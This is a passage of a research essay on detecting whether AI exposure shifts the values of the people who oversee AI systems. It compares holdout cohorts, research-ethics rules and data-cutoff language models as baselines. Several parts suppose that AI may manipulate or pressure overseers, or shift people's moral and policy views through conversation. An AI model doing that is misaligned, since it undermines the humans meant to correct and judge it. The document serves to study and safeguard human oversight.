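Useful experience with AI may carry over from one task to another less well than AI's influence does. The people in Russell's study who used AI only for tasks other than writing recognised its writing no better than chance. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, chatbots that discussed moral dilemmas with people also shifted their views on public policy. These are different kinds of study and the first is very small, but they suggest that partly isolated judges could lack much of the knowledge they need and still have their values influenced to some extent by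 AI.

#### Replace the holdout in cohorts

If each cohort served for two years, its members would arrive with a reasonably recent idea of what AI can do and would have to avoid AI for less time. But each new cohort would have lived with AI for longer before joining. If AI moves the general public's values by 0.05 SD a year, a cohort that joins after four years starts 0.20 SD away from where the first one started. Comparing overseers with the new cohort would then understate the overseers' drift by that amount.

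The developer can estimate the difference by having the outgoing and incoming cohorts judge the same cases in the same week. With 236 people in each, a single comparison has a 95% margin of error of about 0.18 SD, nearly as large as the difference. Adding the results of two handovers increases the margin to about 0.26 SD.

Once departing members have finished their last test, the developer no longer needs to keep them unexposed, so it can also test how much isolation had limited their judgment. It could give them all a full set of facts written by people, let a random half also use a companion, and ask everyone to judge the same cases again. If the facts alone bring their ratings close to the exposed panel's, most of the gap probably came from missing knowledge. If ratings change only among those who used a companion, either the experience taught them something the written facts couldn't,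 or the companion influenced their values in a single sitting.

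## Who would agree to do without AI, and is it right to ask them?

Some people would agree to do without AI for years, but probably not the people whose values a developer most needs to study. Programmers who rely heavily on AI have already begun to turn down experiments that take it away for half of their tasks. It can be right to ask other people if they are adults, can leave whenever they like and risk nothing serious by taking part, though each of these protections makes them a less useful baseline.

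### Programmers who wouldn't work without AI

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran into the problem while studying productivity. In its first experiment, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. To find out whether newer tools had changed this, METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It paid them $50 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. Each programmer described a task before starting it, and a random draw then determined whether they could use AI for it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusts the results.

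Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. One who had taken part in the first experiment wrote "I'm torn", wanting to help but also to keep using AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

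The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the missing people and tasks are the ones for which AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The average saving is 24%, but if she keeps the last two out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 10%.

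METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably discouraged some people, though its interviews suggested that higher expectations of AI were the main reason. Its newest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the difficulty by letting everyone use AI. It compares people using an older model with people using a newer one, and those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is a sensible way to study productivity, but it has no unexposed group.

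### Who would be left in a holdout

Members of a holdout would have to give up much more than METR's programmers did. They would do without AI for every task instead of half of them, at home as well as at work, and for years. METR considered a design more like a holdout, in which each programmer would use AI for everything or for nothing. It concluded that this would stop people from holding back tasks but make more of them refuse to join. METR expects better compliance from shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, but value drift is too slow for a short experiment.

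Refusals do less damage if they come before the random draw, because the two panels are still comparable. But the result applies only to people who were willing to join. Suppose a quarter of overseers would accept a place in the holdout, and AI moves their values by 0.10 SD. The three-quarters who refuse are heavier users, and AI moves their values by 0.30 SD. The average drift across all overseers would be 0.25 SD, but the trial would measure 0.10 SD.

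People who leave after the draw can create a difference between the panels that AI didn't cause. For example, a fifth of each panel might be keen on new technology, and their ratings might rise by 0.5 SD in five years with or without AI, while everyone else's stay the same. If nobody left, each panel's average would rise by 0.10 SD. But if all the enthusiasts quit the holdout and none quit the exposed panel, the holdout's average wouldn't rise, and the developer would see 0.10 SD of drift that AI didn't cause.

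People who already avoid AI on principle are the obvious volunteers. They would stay in the study, but they make a poor comparison group because the principle is itself a value. Someone who refuses AI because she thinks it cheapens human work, or because she distrusts the companies behind it, probably already differs from the average overseer on honesty, authority and privacy, and may respond differently to the next five years of news. She also couldn't join a properly randomized study, because she would have to accept AI use if assigned to the exposed panel. The study can therefore include only people willing to live with or without AI, which excludes both its firmest opponents and its most dependent users.

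### What research ethics allows

Doctors have argued for decades about when research justifies giving some patients less than others. Freedman's *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) starts from the widely held rule that a doctor who knows one of two treatments is better must recommend it. A trial comparing them therefore requires genuine uncertainty about which is better, known as *equipoise*. On the strictest reading, which Freedman calls theoretical equipoise, the evidence for the two treatments must balance exactly. A hunch or the first few results would upset that balance, so hardly any trial could start or finish.

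Freedman proposed clinical equipoise instead. Under this standard, a trial is acceptable if experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better, even if the doctor running it prefers one, and if a successful trial would settle the disagreement. The trial should stop once the evidence is so strong that no open-minded expert who knew the results would still prefer the losing treatment.

This rule is hard to apply to a holdout. The holdout's members need to know whether abstaining will leave them worse off, so the uncertainty has to be about whether several years with AI would be better for an overseer overall, counting time saved, skills lost and anything else that matters to her. Uncertainty about whether AI would change her values isn't enough, because she could still be quite sure that it would raise her income. Freedman points out that medical choices usually combine several such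 considerations too.

His second condition is easier to apply and rules out many holdouts. A team of 20 could reliably detect drift only if it reached about half a standard deviation, so its members would be giving up AI for a study that would probably be inconclusive.

Freedman also denies that a patient's consent is enough, and says a competent doctor shouldn't offer a treatment they judge to be inferior. That seems too strict for a holdout, because a developer isn't its overseers' doctor and people often accept a less convenient job for a good enough reason. Genuine consent can therefore count for more in justifying a holdout than Freedman allows in medicine.

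*The Belmont Report*, which a commission wrote for the US health department in 1979, sets out three principles for research on people. The first, respect for persons, requires that people understand what they are agreeing to and agree freely. The second, beneficence, requires researchers to avoid harm and weigh the remaining risks against the benefits. The third, justice, concerns who bears the burden. The commission's example is the Tuskegee study, which followed poor, rural Black men with syphilis and denied them an effective treatment long after it became generally available, so as not to interrupt the research.

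A holdout whose members know the terms and can leave is very different from Tuskegee, but Tuskegee shows how a study can become indefensible while it is running. If researchers found in the third year that AI help prevented serious illness, they could not keep quiet about it to protect their baseline.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in 2024, covers when researchers may withhold an intervention from a comparison group. Researchers must normally compare a new intervention with the best proven one. If no proven intervention exists, they may give the comparison group nothing. If one does exist, they may withhold it only for compelling scientific reasons, and only if the people who go without it face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm. The declaration covers medical research, and the Belmont commission expressly declined to make policy on social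 experiments, so neither the declaration nor the Belmont Report determines whether an AI holdout is acceptable. They still raise questions that a review committee would ask about whether AI help is a proven benefit and how badly someone could suffer without it.

### Is AI help a proven benefit?

Some of the best evidence comes from education, because schools can give AI to some classes and not others. Three randomized trials reported in 2026 had different results.

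The most favourable result comes from Sierra Leone. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, half the classes used Google's AI tutor in about half of their lessons, with two students to a device and a teacher leading the lesson. The rest were taught as usual. Scores rose by 0.258 SD relative to the usual classes, which the team equates to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488 SD. Stronger students gained more. If the benefit rises steadily with ability, a student one SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD.

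*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Students who used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor during remedial lessons gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in a school year, about as much as other studies have found for the website without AI. Almost all students tried the tutor, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days. When students made mistakes, they usually didn't ask it for help.

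The third trial found harm. Before the University of Maryland offered its own AI assistant to all 40,000 students, it randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their classes (Barshay 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues 2026) compared classes taking the same course and found that grades were 0.37 SD lower in those with the assistant. Students in those classes also took much less part in the course's online activities. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but this result was less certain, according to a conference version of the paper. With only 30 instructors, a few strict or lenient markers could account for some of the difference.

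The trials tested different tools on different students, so their results don't contradict one another. In Sierra Leone the teacher built the lesson around the AI. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that requests for solutions fell from 25% of students' questions in the first week to 10% in the last. In Maryland the assistant may have replaced work students would otherwise have done. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Stanford's AI Hub for Education, 2026) counts 52 studies that can test cause and effect, up from 20 in March, but still warns against generalizing from them to American schools as a whole.

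The evidence from workplaces is more favourable to AI, though it also has gaps. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive, but their firms' output rose by less. With AI agents, this was because people took longer to review the code and sent more of it back. Overseers do this kind of reviewing, so AI may add to their work as well as help with it. A PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers, cited by Platformer, found that 52% of daily AI users linked it to higher pay and 58% to greater job security. These are workers' own impressions, and daily users may have had better jobs to begin with.

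AI help therefore varies too much to count as a single proven benefit. A committee could reasonably find equipoise for an overseer who rates chatbot answers, and reasonably deny it for a programmer whose colleagues, using AI, now finish in two hours what takes her 20. It would also have to reassess this every year, because a tool that slowed programmers down in early 2025 had probably made them faster by the end of that year.

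### Reasons to ask and reasons not to

A holdout group would benefit many people besides the developer, because overseers' judgments shape systems that other people use, and those people can't check whether the overseers' values have drifted. A few hundred informed, paid adults could provide evidence that nobody can get by questioning the overseers. Society accepts larger sacrifices from volunteers in medical trials and people in dangerous jobs.

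Letting everyone use AI also involves experimenting on people. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), Linnet Taylor argues that companies are already testing generative AI on the whole public without the checks introduced after Tuskegee. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, makes a similar point about universities, where every instructor is trying out AI without a comparison group. If exposure could change people's values, the exposed panel is also taking a risk, and a holdout would at least let researchers measure it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only abstaining needs ethical approval, but it doesn't show that abstaining is harmless.

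The disadvantages to members are easy to underestimate because they build up over time. An overseer who misses five years of AI-assisted work may lose promotions and find it harder to change jobs. Hours are a poor measure of her loss because AI also changes which tasks people take on. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much time they saved. Someone without AI may never build the interactive dashboard that a colleague makes quickly with it, so she loses the value of the dashboard, not the many hours she would have needed to build it.

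Members would also lose AI help outside work. A member with puzzling symptoms, or a letter from her landlord's lawyer, couldn't ask a chatbot for advice. If she can't afford a professional, she may get no help at all. That could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and the Declaration of Helsinki doesn't let trials withhold the best proven treatment when doing so adds a risk of serious or irreversible harm.

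Employment makes consent harder to trust. The HHS commission warned about pressure from people in authority, especially where they can impose sanctions. An overseer whose manager invites her to join may suspect that refusing will count against her, or that joining will leave her with the dull work. An outside body could do the recruiting and not tell the developer who refused. It would still have to disclose who accepted, because their employer has to take AI off their computers.

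If the pay is too low, the people who gain most from AI will stay away, as they did from METR's experiment. If it is very high, people in debt may feel unable to refuse, and the holdout will fill up with those who need the money most. The commission calls an excessive or improper reward undue influence. Compensating members for their losses is easier to defend than offering a prize. If abstaining cost each of 236 members $20,000 a year, compensation for five years would come to $23.6 million. Ideally, the exposed panel would be paid the same amount for its logs and yearly tests, so that a difference in income doesn't affect the answers. This would double the total to $47.2 million.

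The hardest objection to meet is that volunteers would be consenting to an unknown future. The commission suggests telling people whatever a reasonable volunteer would want to know, but nobody can tell a recruit what AI will be doing in five years for her friends, her doctor or her rivals for a job. Willingness can also change quickly, as METR found when programmers who had accepted the terms in early 2025 were hesitating before the end of the year. An agreement signed in the first year is therefore weak evidence of what a member would accept in the fourth.

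### What the safeguards cost

Most of these objections have a partial remedy, and the remedies all affect the baseline in some way.

| Safeguard | What it protects | How it weakens the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term of one or two years | Members don't sign away an unknown future | Slow drift may not have appeared yet |
| Exemption for health, legal trouble and emergencies | Members can get help when it matters most | AI reaches them on the subjects they care about most |
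| Isolation at work only | Members keep AI in private life | AI can influence them every evening |
| Free exit, with pay up to the last day | Nobody stays under pressure | Those who miss AI most leave first |
| Retraining at the end | Members can catch up in their careers | They can't serve as a baseline again |
| Independent review | The developer doesn't judge its own study | The reviewers may stop it early |

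Retraining affects the baseline least because it comes after the last test. Offering it earlier, for example through a yearly course on new tools, would be a mistake because the course would itself expose the group to AI.

Exemptions matter for the sort of case the panels judge, even though members would rarely use them. If a member's father falls ill and she spends an evening asking a chatbot about his prognosis and how to break the news to him, she has discussed the care-home dilemma with an AI as it applies to her own family. The developer can ask her to log the conversation and can leave medical cases out of a second analysis. It should still keep her in the main analysis, for the same reason it should keep members who use AI in secret.

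Letting members leave freely causes more trouble. If a quarter of them left each year, a holdout would need about 1,000 people at the start to have 236 after five years, and those 236 would be unusually content without AI. The developer can reduce this bias by paying everyone who leaves to keep taking the yearly test and counting them in their original panel. But many of them will be using AI by then, so the gap between the panels shrinks. Withholding part of the pay until the end would keep more people in, but it would also punish them for leaving, and many might respond by staying enrolled and using AI in secret.

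Having holdouts avoid AI only at work is the cheapest option and by far the most humane, but it is also the most likely to ruin the study. If private use exposed holdouts to half of AI's effect and only three-quarters of the drift occurred within a two-year term, a true drift of 0.20 SD would appear as 0.075 SD, and each panel would need about 1,670 people instead of 236.

Freedman's second condition matters again here because each safeguard makes the study easier on its members but less able to answer its question. If a developer adds enough safeguards without recruiting more people, members will sacrifice less, but their sacrifice will achieve nothing. A committee should therefore judge the design as a whole, starting with whether it needs human volunteers at all. The HHS commission requires researchers to ask this, and here the answer depends on whether old records of human judgment could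 serve instead.

If volunteers are necessary, the most defensible version is probably a large holdout of adults from outside the developer's staff who avoid AI at home and at work for two years. They could use it in an emergency, and the developer would ask for their consent again before extending the term. Unlike the users in Facebook's holdout, they would know they were in one. Even this version would probably miss drift that takes five years to develop, and it would cost much more than the two-panel example suggests.

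### Children

Children would make the cleanest baseline, since a young child may have had almost no contact with AI, but they are also the least able to agree to the study. The HHS commission says researchers should turn to adults before children. It also requires a parent's permission and respect for the child's own objections, and it leaves open whether research with more than minimal risk and no direct benefit to the child is ever acceptable.

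The trial in Sierra Leone kept some children without the AI tutor. Their parents and teachers consented, the students agreed, and an independent national committee approved the plan. But the control classes only continued their normal lessons for eight weeks, and nobody asked them to avoid AI elsewhere. A five-year holdout would take up most of a secondary education. A child in it could fall far behind if the gain in that trial is real and lasts, or she might do better than her friends if the Maryland result is the better guide. Parents can't know which to expect, and she couldn't get those years back.

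There is also little scientific reason to take the risk, because children's values may respond to AI differently from those of adult overseers. Researchers who want to know how AI affects children can study school bans instead.

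## Can old texts and models with early cut-off dates stand in for unexposed people?

Old records can't replace a living holdout, but they can reveal shifts that overseers share with everyone else, which a holdout would miss. A survey answer from 2021 predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so neither ChatGPT nor any later chatbot can have influenced it. The difference between that answer and one given today reflects all of AI's influence since then, but also everything else that has happened in those years.

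Suppose again that AI has moved everyone's values by 0.30 SD and overseers' by another 0.05 SD. Comparing overseers with a holdout would show only the 0.05 SD, whereas comparing them with records from 2021 would show 0.35 SD if nothing else had changed. But if a recession had also pushed opinion 0.20 SD the other way, the comparison with the records would show 0.15 SD, and nobody could separate the two causes.

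### Three kinds of frozen reference

A *frozen reference* is a record of human judgment or writing from before AI could influence it. It can be an archive of survey answers and other judgments, a collection of texts, or a *data-cutoff model*, which is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. None of these is free of all AI influence. Twitter, for example, was already using an algorithm to personalise its timeline in 2016.

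| Frozen reference | What it preserves | Can it answer a new question? | Whose views it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived surveys and judgments | Answers to fixed questions | No | A known sample of people |
| Text collections | What people wrote | Only if somebody wrote about it | Writers whose work survived |
| Data-cutoff models | Patterns in what people wrote | Yes | Nobody in particular |

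Survey archives are the most trustworthy substitute, because real people gave the answers and researchers know who took part. The Dutch panel study recorded adults' values from 2008 to 2020, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong published people's ratings of six moral dilemmas in 2022. A developer could ask its overseers the same questions now. Because it would be comparing different people, the smallest shift it could reliably detect would be 2.8 × √(1/archive + 1/overseers) standard deviations (SD), where "archive" and "overseers" are the number of people in each group. An archive can't grow, so however many overseers the developer tested, it couldn't reliably detect a shift below about 0.17 SD with the 288 people who rated the dilemmas, or 0.07 SD with the 1,599 who completed the Dutch study.

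A more serious problem is that overseers may always have differed from these people. If programmers already cared less about tradition than other adults did in 2021, a gap today would not be evidence of drift. The best archive would therefore be the judgments that the developer's own overseers recorded before late 2022, along with the cases they judged.

Old survey questions also rarely fit a new purpose. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, screened about 460 questions and found only 41 that call for a moral judgment and make sense both in 1930 and today. One rejected question was whether smoking causes lung cancer, where a change in the answers would reflect medical knowledge instead of morals. Asking people today how they would have answered years ago can't replace the missing data, because later events may distort their memories.

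Text collections cover many more subjects, but a search of medical blogs from 2021 might find hundreds of opinions about telling patients the truth and none about a family asking a care assistant to hide it. Models with early cut-off dates are attractive because they can respond to questions that nobody in the collection considered.

### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cut-off because American copyright has expired on works up to that date.

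They also trained a twin on modern web pages, with the same architecture and amount of computation, which the talkie-lm model notes suggest using for controlled comparisons. Suppose both models complete a sentence about the care-home dilemma many times, and 70% of talkie's completions favor hiding the diagnosis, compared with 30% of the twin's. Because the models have the same design, the 40-point difference must come mainly from their training text.

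Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Chronologic* that the texts matter. They tested whether models gave a higher probability to genuine passages from 1831 to 1930 than to wrong or anachronistic alternatives. When the task was to write something for a particular social setting, talkie ranked a genuine answer first 24.9% of the time, and its twin did so 13.6% of the time. When the task was to fill gaps in old texts, the figures were 39.5% and 18.2%. Some of this advantage reflects period style instead of period opinions, because a model trained on the web assigns higher probability to long answers in modern prose.

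The twins' training texts differ in more than age. Talkie learned from books and patents full of scanning errors, while its twin learned from web pages. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on raw machine-read pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, or 70% after simple cleaning. Comparing the twins therefore measures the effect of the whole corpus, including its genres and scanning errors, and not of age alone.

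An ordinary chatbot would make a worse comparison. Yakura and colleagues had talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete 12 sentences on contested subjects such as contraception and the death penalty, and the models took opposite sides on ten. But in 94 of 300 early attempts, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers restricted it to two possible verdicts. Its reluctance to take a side probably comes from its chat training rather than from the age of its training texts.

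Talkie's cut-off is far too early for a study of overseers. If the overseers' answers differed from Talkie's on whether a married woman should take a job, the cause would be most of a century of social change. A developer needs the same kind of twin models, but with one cut-off before ChatGPT's release and the other after it.

### Models that stop closer to 2022

Researchers at the University of Zurich have built a family of models called Ranke-4B. The models have 4 billion parameters and are trained on 80 billion tokens of historical text, with cut-offs at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to daily.dev. Comparing the 1939 and 1946 versions could show how writing changed over the Second World War. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs* that they train separate models because telling a modern one to ignore later events doesn't remove its knowledge of them, just as a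 historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't forget the war that followed.

Finance researchers have built the models whose cut-off dates are closest to the one a developer needs. They want to test whether a model could have predicted share prices from the news, and the test is invalid if the model was trained on text that reveals what happened. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced two series, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with cut-offs starting in 1999. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added versions that follow instructions.

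Two newer series of models have yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024. For *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text in date order. They saved a copy at the end of each year's text, so later copies were trained on more text than earlier ones. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve smaller models from scratch on about 100 billion tokens each. These models are weaker but better matched to one another, because each had the same amount of training. In either series, a developer should use the 2021 version, because text from 2022 may include a month of writing influenced by ChatGPT.

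Some ordinary open models would also work. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) lists several whose training text ends in September 2020, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

A yearly series can also reveal a trend from before ChatGPT. Suppose the share of completions that favor hiding the diagnosis rises steadily from 36% for the 2013 model to 40% for the 2021 model. The same trend would reach 41.5% by 2024. If the 2024 model's share is 46%, the extra 4.5 points might come from AI, the pandemic or chance variation between training runs. Even if AI is the cause, people may not have changed their minds, because chatbots wrote some of the newer web pages.

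These models are also weak. Kelly and colleagues say that avoiding later text reduces performance "very little", but their best model averages 58% on seven standard tests, compared with 69% for a Google model of similar size without a cut-off. Its chat version meets only about 31% of the requirements in an instruction-following test. It can process 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, which a single transcript from the AI companion case would fill. Yan and colleagues' models do no better than guessing on a broad exam with four options per question. Such models can finish a sentence about a dilemma but are unlikely to be able to assess a case file.

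### How later influence gets in

A model's cut-off date is only as reliable as the dates on its training documents. Levine and colleagues report that an earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and describe his New Deal laws. The released version still contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books can carry modern introductions and footnotes, and some files have the wrong date. Modern software for reading scanned pages can also insert invented modern facts.

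*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information from after a model's cut-off date gets into the model. The researchers asked models about historical events and counted the answers that gave correct information beyond what was in the question. Talkie's chat version did so for 53.3% of 719 events before its cut-off and 0.9% of 1,025 events after it, or about nine events. The researchers' own model, TypewriterLM, has a cut-off of 1913 but gave correct information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to library records that date a journal by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s could be dated to before 1913.

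Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may also leak in and are harder to detect. A developer can test whether a model has information about the United Nations, but can't so easily tell whether a modern preface has made the model more tolerant. Dating is less of a problem for series built from web pages, because a page's date is usually when a program saved it. As Yan and colleagues note, a page saved in 2015 may be from the 1990s, but it can't be from 2023.

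Chat training creates a different problem, which is worse when the model is a baseline for overseers, because a modern AI helps decide how it answers. To make talkie a better conversationalist, Levine and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it towards the ones Claude preferred. Claude's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They then trained talkie further on conversations it had held with another Claude model. They acknowledge that this training shapes its behaviour in anachronistic ways, and an earlier version answered in lists afterwards. A historian might accept some modern habits in the answers, but a developer wants a reference from before AI.

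Luo and colleagues therefore built their training answers from old documents, using only words in the source passage and a short list of common function words. Yan and colleagues did much the same with web pages. This keeps out later facts, but modern AI models still helped to choose the documents and write the questions. Kelly and colleagues used existing modern training examples and removed references to later events, but this doesn't remove later attitudes. It would be safer to skip chat training and compare the probabilities the original model assigns to different endings of a sentence.

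Everything used with the model needs a cut-off too. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) warns that the tools that find documents for a model to read can reintroduce later information. A model's answer about its own cut-off is also unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists Anthropic's stated cut-off for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as April 2024, but the model's own answer was September 2022, and tests pointed to September 2023 and March 2024.

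### Could a modern model imitate an earlier one?

Telling a capable modern model to answer like an overseer in 2021 would be much cheaper. The closest evidence comes from *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025), which tested whether models could write like authors from 1905 to 1914.

They first asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to continue passages from that period. A separate model, trained to date prose, estimated when each continuation was written. Most of GPT-4o's continuations looked like twenty-first-century writing, and showing it 20 examples instead of one didn't help. Continuations from GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, were given dates close to those of real passages, though the writing was less coherent. A smaller version of GPT-4o did equally well on dates after fine-tuning (extra training) on about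 2,000 passages from the period.

People were harder to fool. The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. Three experts judged whether models' answers to questions about them were plausible for 1914. They accepted 64% of GPT-4o's answers and 80% of a fine-tuned model's, but found the task difficult and often had to look things up. Other experts then saw four unlabelled answers to each question and tried to pick the genuine one. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% and GPT-4o's 10%. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliable simulation may require training on period text from the start.

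Results from newer models weaken that conclusion, at least for writing. The *Chronologic* tests also had models write their own answers, and scored them on a scale where genuine passages average 90. GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, while talkie's chat version scored 32.9. But the modern models still exaggerated how the past differed from the present, for instance by making female characters too pious. If a model exaggerated how 2021 differed from the present, overseers would seem to have drifted further than they had.

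A better imitation wouldn't solve the problem, because a current model has learned from text and feedback produced after 2022, some of it by other AI systems. If AI's influence has made the model's representation of how people judged in 2021 wrong, comparing overseers with the model can't reveal the error.

### From claims about texts to claims about people

Even a model with a perfect cut-off may not represent the general population of its time. The historian Benjamin Breen (2026), in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, asked talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. When he asked 70 times about its age, job and home, it usually described a man, often in London and in an occupation such as physician or journalist. Such men wrote much of what was printed. A model trained on web pages from 2021 would instead be biased towards people who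 write a lot online.

Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, argues that such models represent surviving archives rather than past minds or populations. It sets out a "validity ladder" with three levels of claim, which the care-home dilemma can illustrate:

- A *textual* claim is about documents, such as "web pages from 2021 more often call hiding a diagnosis cruel than kind".
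- A *discursive* claim is about how a group discussed the subject, such as "in 2021, people writing about elderly care treated honesty as the norm".
- A *population-level* claim is about people, such as "most overseers in 2021 would have refused to hide the diagnosis".

Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it. Measuring value drift requires a claim about a population, because the developer wants to know what its overseers would have thought without AI. The developer can use a model trained on text to form a hypothesis about this, but needs evidence from people to confirm it.

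Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available poll results on eight questions, and the two agreed on five. Coin flips would agree with the polls on at least five of eight about 36% of the time, so this is hardly any evidence that talkie reflects public opinion. The comparison also put talkie at a disadvantage, because regular polling began after its cut-off and one of the polls dates from 1962. A model with a 2021 cut-off would be easier to test, since many surveys from that year exist.

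### One dilemma, three kinds of respondent

Suppose a developer adds a model with a 2021 cut-off date to the two-panel study. Overseers, holdout members and the model all complete the same sentence: "Hiding a grim diagnosis from an elderly father because his family asks is …, because …" The model does so 1,000 times. Scorers who don't know where an answer came from decide whether it expresses approval.

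| Share of answers approving | First year | Fifth year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed overseers | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| Holdout | 40% | 49% | 9 points |
| Model with a 2021 cut-off | 46% | 46% | 0 |

Comparing the panels attributes three points to the overseers' extra contact with AI, and the model adds nothing to this. The overseers went from six points below the model to six points above it, a change of 12 points that the developer already knew from testing the overseers twice. The model's score never changes, so subtracting it can't remove the effects of five years of news. A developer that skipped the first test and compared overseers with the model only in the fifth year would find a gap of six points and miss half of the change.

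A frozen model is more useful for questions that nobody asked in the first year. Suppose overseers start to face requests to hide a diagnosis from a patient's employer, and the developer wants to know how they would have judged these five years earlier. The model can provide an estimate, and the developer can check its accuracy on old cases. Say its approval rate on 20 first-year cases was six points too high on average, and the errors had an SD of 12 points. The developer would subtract six points from the model's estimate for the new case, but the margin of error would still be about 25 points either way. Averaging over 20 new cases would cut the margin to about eight points, if the model's errors on them were independent and similar to those on the old cases. That could reveal a large drift but not the three points in the table.

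Running the model 10,000 times would measure its answer more precisely but wouldn't bring that answer closer to what people thought.

The developer should also keep the model's answers away from both panels, because talking to a model from the past still exposes holdout members to AI. Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5, typically for 22 minutes. Before and after, participants rated how much people today and people a century ago valued being kind and honest. At first, both groups thought people had valued these things more in the past. Talking to talkie narrowed that gap by 0.79 points more, on a seven-point scale, than talking to GPT-5.5 did. There was little sign that participants reconsidered their own values, but the researchers measured only the immediate effect.

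### A reference that can't change its mind

A frozen reference doesn't age, leave for another job or need compensation, and AI can't influence it indirectly through other people. A developer can ask the same model new questions in ten years, but can't count on being able to do that with a holdout member.

But the model will still know nothing about events after its cut-off. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie described a 2026 in which steamships take ten days to travel between London and New York. Models with more recent cut-offs have the same problem. When Yan and colleagues asked one of their models about Claude Code, a programming tool released after its cut-off, it made up an answer. A model with a 2021 cut-off might likewise complete a sentence about deleting an AI companion without reliable information about what people now use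 companions for.

A model with an early cut-off date also can't decide to accept a new view. If a study found that patients cope better when they learn their diagnosis early, a holdout member could read it, argue with colleagues, and then change her mind or refuse to. The developer could add the same study to the model's prompt, and the completions might change, but that would show only how such a text tends to continue, not that anyone had accepted the argument. The model therefore can't show whether unexposed people, given the same evidence, would have come to agree with the overseers.

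Old records can only partly replace volunteers in a holdout group. They can show how far overseers' judgments have moved on questions asked before 2022, but finding out how much of that movement AI caused requires living people with different amounts of exposure to it.

Developers can still create better records for the future. Overseers' judgments today are not free of AI influence, but they will predate the systems of 2030. Overseers should record their verdicts and reasons on many more cases than current tests need, because nobody can go back to ask the questions that were left out.

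## If the two groups diverge, does that show the overseers' values have been corrupted?

No, but a gap between the panels is a reason to investigate the overseers, the holdout and the study itself. AI may have manipulated the overseers, but it may also have taught them something, or the holdout may be the group that changed. A developer can gather evidence to separate these explanations, but it can't measure whether a genuine change in values was for the worse, because that judgment depends on values, which are what the panels disagree about.

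### What else could explain the result

| Result | Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | AI manipulated or pressured the overseers | Overseers moved towards whatever their own assistant favours and can't explain why |
| Gap | Overseers learned something sound | They can give reasons that persuade people who haven't used AI, and can say what the old view got right |
| Gap | Overseers know more facts | The gap closes when both panels have the same facts |
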